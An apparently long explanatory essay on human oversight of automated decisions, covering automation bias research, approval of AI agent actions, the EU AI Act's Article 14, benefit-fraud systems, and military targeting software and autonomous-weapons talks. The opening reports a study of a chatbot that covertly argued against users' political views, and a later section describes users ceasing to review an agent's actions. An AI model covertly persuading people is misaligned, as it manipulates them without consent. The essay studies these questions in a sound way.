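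In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. In an experiment with 3,160 people, eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

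The two studies are compatible because the large effects come from direct argument. The studies concern donations and political opinions, so they don't show how a benefits official would respond, but they raise a doubt about the common proposal to let reviewers question the software. If the housing official asks why the claim is marked "refuse", the answer may expose the old income figure, or it may be a very persuasive case for the wrong result.

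### Approving what an agent wants to do

AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just recommend them, often ask the user's permission before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 93 per cent of these requests. Like a low override rate, this high approval rate could reflect careful or careless review, but a person who approves dozens of requests an hour is likely to stop checking them.

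Many users stop approving individual steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from approving each step (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening (being "on the loop"). This could be better oversight if they stop the agent when it matters, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions they missed.

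### What leads people astray, and what helps

People follow machine advice too much when they have come to trust the machine because it has been right, when its answer seems to come with evidence, and when disagreeing takes time or could get them into trouble. They follow it too little when they have firm preferences or consider themselves experts. Lack of feedback makes both mistakes harder to correct.

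Whether machine advice helps can depend on how it is explained. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists who worked alone, while the other two groups showed no clear improvement. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

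The five-option list misled radiologists the most. When its top suggestion was wrong, they adopted it in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. With the other formats, they adopted wrong diagnoses in about 25 to 31 per cent of cases. This raises doubts about the FDA's old rule that software had to offer a list of options to be exempt, even though a list sounds safer.

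Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. In their figures, radiologists who saw this reasoning rejected wrong answers more often than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Part of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it didn't. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this.

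Another approach is to warn people about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which were wrong. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually was, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the output of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light is also more machine advice, and will probably be green when all the models make the same mistake.

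In the hiring experiment, bias was 13 per cent lower among participants who first took a test meant to reveal unconscious associations, according to HR Dive. That is a modest gain compared with giving participants an unbiased AI, which left no gap.

An AI can also withhold advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input useful, and it withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

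Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill most highly, acceptance was 38.2 per cent with constant advice and 53.3 per cent with the selective AI. Among the rest, it was 73.4 per cent with constant advice and 68.1 per cent with the selective AI, a difference small enough to be chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy didn't predict it. The self-rated experts also found the selective AI less tiring. Selective advice seems to have kept them receptive rather than made them more so, because those who received constant advice became less receptive as the experiment went on.

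The researchers chose at random when the AI stayed silent, and all its advice was sound, so the result reflects people's reactions, not any benefit from withholding bad answers. When the selective AI was silent, the constant one recommended a different option. For anyone who had already chosen well, that option was at best as good as their own. Some of the experts may have tired of needless corrections. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that the number of disagreements explained the decline, but with so few experts they could easily have missed such an effect.

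Accepting more of the AI's advice did no harm in this experiment because the AI was never wrong. At the housing agency, the same design would help confident officials who ignore good recommendations. It could make matters worse with an official who already signs everything, unless the AI stayed silent on the doubtful claims, so that someone had to open the file.

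## Do rules that require a human decision protect people?

Legislators know that people often accept wrong advice from machines. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, but the Act still relies on human overseers as one of its main protections against faulty AI.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems for employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A housing agency in the EU that used AI to score claims would therefore probably have to comply. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, here the software's developer, and the *deployer*, here the agency.

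Providers must design each system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. They can build safeguards into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations;
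- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely, for example with a stop button.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, where a false match could do the most harm.

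The duty on automation bias is modest. Providers must make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, and a training module and a note on the screen might be enough. When European researchers warned recruiters and bankers that an AI could lead them to discriminate, the warning didn't change how often they followed the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also finds that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

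Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act because it didn't require deployers to train overseers, give them authority or protect them from fatigue. The final version partly fixes this by requiring deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority (Compliance Kit, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*) and to give them the necessary support. A court might decide that support includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time.

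An overseer may also have good reason not to override a system. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that the Act requires someone who can override AI systems, while the systems penalise that person. A model determines which of a user's corrections count as normal, and may force the user to start over. Crootof and colleagues describe a more serious risk for American doctors. Many states require doctors to consult a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution.

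No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amending law to postpone it. According to the law firm Cooley, that law took effect on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the housing software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidance first.

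Such standards will be hard to write. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess human oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't test an official's awareness of automation bias that way.

### Why Green thinks oversight policies fail

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

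One flaw is that people can't do what the policies require. For example, police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green thinks finding those mistakes is harder than making the prediction.

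This probably goes too far. Green also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Radiologists have since done better with some forms of AI advice than without it. Still, the evidence shows that legislators can't assume that oversight will be effective.

The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes poor software seem acceptable. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps determine what support job seekers get. When critics raised concerns, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Green finds a similar contradiction in the Loomis ruling. The court praised risk scores for improving sentencing but upheld the sentence because the scores hadn't changed it, and there is no reason to use scores that can't change any sentences.

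Oversight can also move blame down an organisation. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology's suppliers and the police chief both blamed the officers who used it. The chief said, "What failed was a horrible investigation," though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief and the suppliers gave them a tool that was nearly always wrong.

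Green proposes that agencies improve software that needs frequent overrides or stop using it. This is persuasive for Detroit's system, but less so for software that errs twice in 100 cases, which may be well worth using and still worth checking.

### Evidence before use

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify a system before using it. The process has two stages.

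In the first stage, the agency publishes a written case for the system. Some uses would be banned however accurate the software is, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For any other use, the agency must show how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. Trustworthy software could largely decide matters that follow fixed rules. People should decide alone when a decision needs much discretion and the software is poor. In cases between these two, people would also decide alone unless research showed that the software helped them.

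If people and software will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it in experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would use the system, and monitoring it after it is introduced. For example, the housing agency would have to report how many planted errors its officials caught.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the case and can reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on each proposed use, and the city council discusses it at a public meeting before voting.

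Green's proposal would put the burden of proof on the managers who choose the software and can change it. But councillors can approve a long report without reading it, much as officials approve refusals. Green's default also favours existing practice, although unaided officials have never had to pass such a test. If they make more mistakes than the software would, each month of review results in extra mistakes.

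### The person nearest the accident

What happened to the Detroit officers fits the pattern Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

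Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no instrument that directly showed the cooling water level in the reactor core, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks.

Safety rules can also leave human operators with the blame. Regulators count an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed over control, and the confused pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. By the regulators' definition the autopilot hadn't failed, which left only the pilots to blame.

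On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was meant to watch the road and brake if necessary, but video showed her looking down shortly before the crash, and police believed she was streaming a television show. The car's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car would probably have stopped it in time, but Uber disabled that feature whenever its own system was driving.

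Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. No engineer or manager faced charges, and Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family.

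Vasquez was partly to blame. She could have watched the road, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that her distraction was the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Under the tracing condition, several people can share responsibility for a death, but only Vasquez was convicted.

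*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should account for this when assigning responsibility. Article 14 could have the opposite effect. If an official has had the training and has an override button, the agency can more easily blame the official for a mistake.

### What is the person there to do?

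Crootof and colleagues accept much of this criticism but don't conclude that people are useless in the loop. They blame legislators who notice that a machine lacks some human ability, add a person and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide up work.

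In their view, a law should specify what the person is for. They identify nine roles, which the table applies to the housing office.

| Role | What the official would do | What the official would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Find errors, bias and unusual circumstances | The file, enough time and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over when the software breaks down | Regular practice at deciding claims alone |
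| Justificatory | Explain the refusal | Knowledge of how the software reached it |
| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person | Time to hear from her |
| Accountability | Answer for mistakes | Real control, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something | Only to be there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A limit on how fast claims go through |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Only to be there |
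| Interface | Help claimants to use the system | Familiarity with the forms and the jargon |

A rule that simply requires "human review" doesn't specify whether the official must explain refusals or correct errors. To explain refusals, an official needs to understand the software but doesn't need the power to overrule it, as they would to correct errors. The cheapest way for an agency to comply is to appoint an official who can do neither.

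Specifying the human's role also exposes weak arguments. Professional bodies may say their members must stay involved to catch mistakes when they mainly want to protect jobs. Protecting jobs may be a good aim, but if the concern is accuracy, a law could require better software instead.

Agencies and firms will not readily admit that they employ someone to take the blame. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter regulation for those that describe the role honestly and fines for those that don't. This would help only if a regulator checked what the officials did.

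### Review, appeal and redesign

The best-known figures on whether human review corrects errors come from Michigan, where the unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed.

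Out of every 1,000 accusations, 930 were wrong without a reviewer and 440 were wrong with one. The reviewers may not account for the whole difference, since the cases that reached them may have been different. Even with review, the error rate was terrible, and a law that required human review of every accusation would have permitted it.

Michigan's victims could contest the accusations in theory, but many didn't know they had been accused. Green similarly objects that any right to human intervention after a decision helps only people who know about it and can get by while they wait, and that the harm has already begun by then. The low appeal rate alleged in the UnitedHealth case supports this objection. Appeals can correct errors, but there is little evidence that most errors are appealed.

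Collective action achieved more. By August 2017, Michigan had reversed 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million. To settle a class action, the state also agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Even those who had never appealed could benefit, but the refunds came only after people had lost wages and tax refunds they were owed.

Michigan could have prevented most of the harm earlier. The system's designers could have made it wait for a reply before taking any money, and managers could have tested it on a few hundred old cases before deploying it. Someone with the authority to withdraw it could have done so when the first reviews showed how often it was wrong. Each of these decisions would have protected thousands of people at once, which a reviewer who checks one case at a time cannot do.

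Crootof and colleagues likewise want governments to regulate the whole system, including the screens, the training and the employer's incentives. They cite American rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, but accept that such heavy regulation may cost too much where failures are less dangerous.

Control over design still depends on people who look at individual cases. Michigan's managers could have learned that MIDAS was wrong only if someone had compared its accusations with the facts.

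### When review adds errors

Suppose the housing agency receives 100,000 claims a year and its software alone gets 96,000 right. The law then requires an official to decide each claim. The officials correct 1,000 of the software's 4,000 errors but change 2,000 correct results to wrong ones, so the agency now makes 5,000 errors. Even at five minutes a claim, the reviews take more than 8,000 hours a year.

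Review improves accuracy only if:

*c × e > f × (1 − e)*

Here *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of its correct results that they spoil. If the software errs on 4 per cent of claims and reviewers catch half of the errors, they add more errors than they remove once they spoil more than about 2.1 per cent of correct results. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the limit falls to about 0.5 per cent. Reviewers therefore need to be more accurate as the software improves, although they will have less practice at finding mistakes.

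Review helps 1,000 claimants, but 2,000 others get a wrong result that the software alone would have avoided. The legislators who wanted to protect claimants don't bear the harm from these errors. Some of the 2,000 lose their rent money, and others receive money they aren't entitled to, at taxpayers' expense unless the agency recovers it.

A rule that requires a human decision might give claimants someone who listens to them, explains the decision and answers for it. Crootof and colleagues suggest that this could justify keeping judges at the centre of sentencing even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately. They distinguish two arguments from dignity. Under the stronger one, a decision is more respectful simply because a person made it. Under the weaker one, respect depends on what the person does, such as hearing the claimant's side. An official who signs 400 refusals a day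 without reading them shows claimants no respect under the weaker argument, and it is hard to see much under the stronger one.

People may be more willing to accept a decision if a person signs it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Greater acceptance is a doubtful benefit if the person who signs has changed nothing, because a claimant may accept a refusal that she ought to challenge.

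The best argument for requiring human decisions is that software repeats its mistakes. The software is more accurate overall, but suppose all 4,000 of its errors affect people with irregular wages. A claimant in this group who applies three years running will be wrongly refused every time. If officials working alone made mistakes on a random 5 per cent of claims, the chance of three wrong decisions in a row would be 1 in 8,000. The software's measured accuracy may also be out of date, for example after a change in the rules, and thousands of people could suffer before anyone noticed.

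However, a claimant who loses her home through an official's mistake is no better off because a person made it. If people had to choose a system before they knew their own circumstances, many would presumably choose the one that made fewer mistakes. Repeated errors are also easier to correct once someone has found them. The agency could fix the rule for irregular wages and repay everyone affected, but it would have to find 5,000 scattered human errors one by one.

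Requiring an official to sign every decision is also a poor way to discover a repeated error. Officials who defer to the software will repeat its mistakes, and even careful ones may miss the pattern because each sees only some of the claims. The agency could instead have officials decide a random 1,000 claims a year without seeing the software's answer. About 40 of these would involve the error, all from people with irregular wages, which should be enough for someone to notice. Officials would review about a hundredth as many claims, so they could spend an hour on each and still need only an eighth of the time.

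Sampling wouldn't give each claimant a hearing, but the agency could offer human review to anyone who asked, as British law requires after many solely automated decisions. It could also publish the error rates of both the software and the officials, so that claimants who preferred a person would know how much accuracy they might be giving up. To meet Green's objection that such a right comes too late, the agency could write to each claimant before refusing a claim. If it also kept paying existing tenants until the deadline for asking had passed, it would bear some of the cost of delay itself.

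## Who decides on a strike when software selects the targets?

An army can't undo a strike the way an agency can later pay a housing benefit it wrongly refused, so a human check has to catch a mistaken target before the attack. International talks on the subject have concentrated on weapons that pick their own targets, but much of the targeting software that armies use suggests targets to a person, who then approves them.

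### Weapons that choose and software that nominates

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) met in Geneva to draft rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 member states. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that patrols a road for two hours and attacks any vehicle it classifies as a tank fits this definition. It does so even if a person entered the description of a tank, because setting a target's parameters doesn't take a weapon outside the definition.

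Target-nomination software is a kind of decision support. It might search phone records, intercepted messages and aerial images, then suggest a person or building to an officer. The officer approves the target, and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb. Because a person intervenes between selection and attack, the software doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the officer never rejects a suggestion. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore ban a drone that picks out and attacks a single tank without restricting software that picks out thousands of people.

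In September 2026, shortly before the experts adopted their final text, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how to read the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" is understood to mean one that the personnel behind the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they specify only a class of targets and the system chooses within it, the definition still covers the system. It isn't clear how this applies to an officer who approves a name that software supplied. If the officer knew nothing about the person except that the software had picked them, it is more accurate to say that the software determined the target, though an army would presumably reply that the officer did so by giving final approval.

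International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Like the duty to inquire in the Tameside case, this rule concerns what the decision-maker found out, so it applies whether a person or a program suggested the target. But it sets no minimum time for verification, and armies disagree with their critics about what is feasible during a war.

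### Twenty seconds for a name

The best-known account of software that nominates targets is about Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham published the account in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, drawing on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, for example, could raise a person's rating. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. The number rose and fell as the army moved the rating threshold, just as it would if the benefits agency moved its own.

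About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then approved general use of the list and did not require officers to look at the intelligence behind a name or ask why the machine had chosen it. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This officer claimed to have had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

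Other software, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. If a man was marked by mistake, the strike could therefore kill a whole family with no connection to any armed group.

The Israeli military denied much of this. In a statement that the *Guardian* published, it said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

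In both accounts, a person approves each target. They conflict over whether that person examined anything, and written directives can't resolve this, just as Uber's protocols couldn't in Amsterdam. Officers under pressure can also treat a database as a list of targets even if nobody intended it as one. The six officers are anonymous and mostly described the first weeks of the war, so their account may not hold for later periods. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open and how many names they rejected would show much more, but the military hasn't published any.

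If the officers' account is right, the person who spent 20 seconds on a target approved it without deciding on it. They had the last word and could apparently have refused, but they used no information of their own, and the only reason they could have given was that the target was male. The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake but not a civilian man, so the software's influence on the decision about him would have been close to 1.

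Commanders made the important decisions when they chose the threshold, approved the list after the sample and set the number of civilians whose deaths they would accept. The measured error rate was 10 per cent, so they could foresee that about 3,700 of the 37,000 names might be wrong. Because they knew the risk and could have reduced it, there is no responsibility gap. Although they had considerable control over the campaign as a whole, hardly anyone controlled whether a particular man on the list lived.

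The sample served as a reason to stop checking individuals, although it showed only that the list was about 90 per cent accurate, not which names were wrong.

### Targeting software since 2025

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI after the war began. The military used some of this AI to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which staff could then compare with the results of its own targeting systems. An intelligence officer told the agency that a spreadsheet called "finals", which listed at least 1,000 school pupils taking an exam, had ended up in several people's profiles as the only evidence against them. The officer opened the file and noticed the mistake, which a check of the target's sex would have missed. The military said its analysts use AI to help identify targets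 and then examine them independently with senior officers.

Other armies are buying similar tools. In March 2025 NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system combines data from many sources to show commanders possible targets. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how a US Army corps used Maven in exercises. About 20 people could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, and the corps hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target, the same time the benefits official has for each claim.

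Weapons that complete an attack without human involvement are a separate development, and the evidence about them is less clear. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries already use weapons capable of selecting and attacking targets without human intervention. Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (August 2026) reports that some anti-missile systems work entirely by themselves, but that nobody has confirmed that a weapon has selected and attacked people without human involvement. The two reports are compatible because "targets" can include incoming missiles as well as people.

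Ukraine's military believes that Russia has begun to use attack drones that operate independently as they approach a target. According to Digi.no, Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of one that had killed three people at a petrol station in July. If a Russian operator had picked the petrol station and the drone only steered itself there, a person selected the target. If the drone chose what to hit when it arrived, it would count as an autonomous weapon under the experts' definition. Investigators may struggle to determine from the wreckage which of these happened.

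### One commander under three standards

Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy advance and has two tools. One is a set of 20 drones that can search a valley and attack armoured vehicles by themselves. The other is a program that lists 100 people as likely enemy fighters. She can attack each person with ordinary aircraft once she approves that name.

The campaign group Article 36 asked for *meaningful human control* over individual attacks. To have that control when using the drones, the commander would need to know what they might mistake for an armoured vehicle, and to launch them only where and when she could foresee the results. When using the list, she would need enough time and evidence to notice a wrong name. The standard applies to both tools because it concerns what she can know and change.

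American commanders work under Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon policy that the department rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to build weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase Saxton still quoted in 2026. It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and the United States has explained that the judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. A weapon that only suggests targets counts as semi-autonomous and needs no such review, as long as an operator selects the target.

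The experts' draft of December 2025 combined the rival terms by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It was the most specific of the three about what this involves. Under the draft, states should, among other measures, limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out alone. People must also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and the weapon must not significantly change its mission without human intervention.

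| Standard | 20 drones that choose vehicles themselves | A list of 100 people for her to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | She must understand their likely mistakes and be able to foresee and limit the results | She must have the time, evidence and freedom to reject a wrong name |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior officials normally review the drones first, and she judges when and where to launch them | No senior review, so long as she selects the targets |
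| UN draft of December 2025 | She works within limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, and can deactivate the drones | Not covered, because she intervenes before each attack |

All three standards would leave her bound by the law of armed conflict, but only meaningful human control would add anything substantial for the list. The directive is the only one of the three that is binding, and it binds only American forces.

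The draft also asked states to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. That is sensible for a commander who trusts her drones too much, but the draft didn't cover an officer who approves names from a list, where the bias is at least as dangerous.

### What the experts removed

Early on 5 September 2026, the experts adopted their final report, which affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons or ethical considerations. It also leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, so a commander who refused to launch drones because their maker couldn't explain their errors would find less support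 in it. She could still argue that nobody understood the drones' likely effects, because In den Bosch's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* mentions a requirement that people can understand such effects.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had wanted two further limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, since a machine might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also proposes restricting these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but a weapon might strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. The commander could still send her drones against armoured vehicles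 under these rules, which also wouldn't affect her list of 100 people.

States agreed on the words "control" and "judgment" much more than on any duty that follows from them. Türkiye put on record that the agreed text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia told a later meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. Austria, which wanted a treaty, complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

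### The Review Conference of November 2026

Treaty members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Many states supported a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the text, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 members. It also counted 130 states, not all CCW members, that had at some point supported a binding instrument in general. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots listed 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news site Jurist.

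The CCW works by consensus, which in practice lets any member block a decision. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A protocol would bind the states that joined it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a protocol within a year.

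*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By the last night, the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates considered a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the other two terms had been removed.

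Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reports, and opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. Türkiye had said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for such a treaty.

The conference agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and member states will decide. Until then, no new international rule binds the commander, and Russia or the United States can still block such a rule afterwards.

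The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ministry has a point, because the experts previously had to formulate only elements of an instrument and must now draft the instrument itself. But that instrument does not have to be binding.

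Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW, as governments did when they negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, so a similar treaty might stigmatise autonomous weapons without binding the armies most likely to use them. It would also leave out software like Lavender unless its drafters chose a broader definition.

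### The decision to use nuclear weapons

When US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. The principle applies only to nuclear weapons, the statement isn't a treaty, and Russia took no part in it.

A rule that only the president can order a nuclear strike protects the president's authority but doesn't address advice. A president who has a few minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles will depend heavily on the system that produced the warning. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

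An incident in 1983 illustrates why human judgment needs to be informed. Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would hardly begin with only five. Petrov didn't have the authority to launch anything, but he had his own reason to doubt the report, so his superiors never had to decide whether to believe it.

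### Does it matter whether a machine chose the victim?

Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that even a perfectly accurate one would wrong the people it killed. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made this case in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and in later articles. He wrote that a machine treats a person as an object, a set of data that matches a target. Nobody considers whether that person has to die, and the victim can't appeal to anyone's mercy. He thought the objection would remain even if such weapons saved lives overall.

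The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that someone who takes a life lawfully has to judge that the killing is justified, much as a judge has to weigh a case before passing sentence. He held that automated processes can't make that judgement, and that a killing without it is arbitrary even if the victim was a lawful target.

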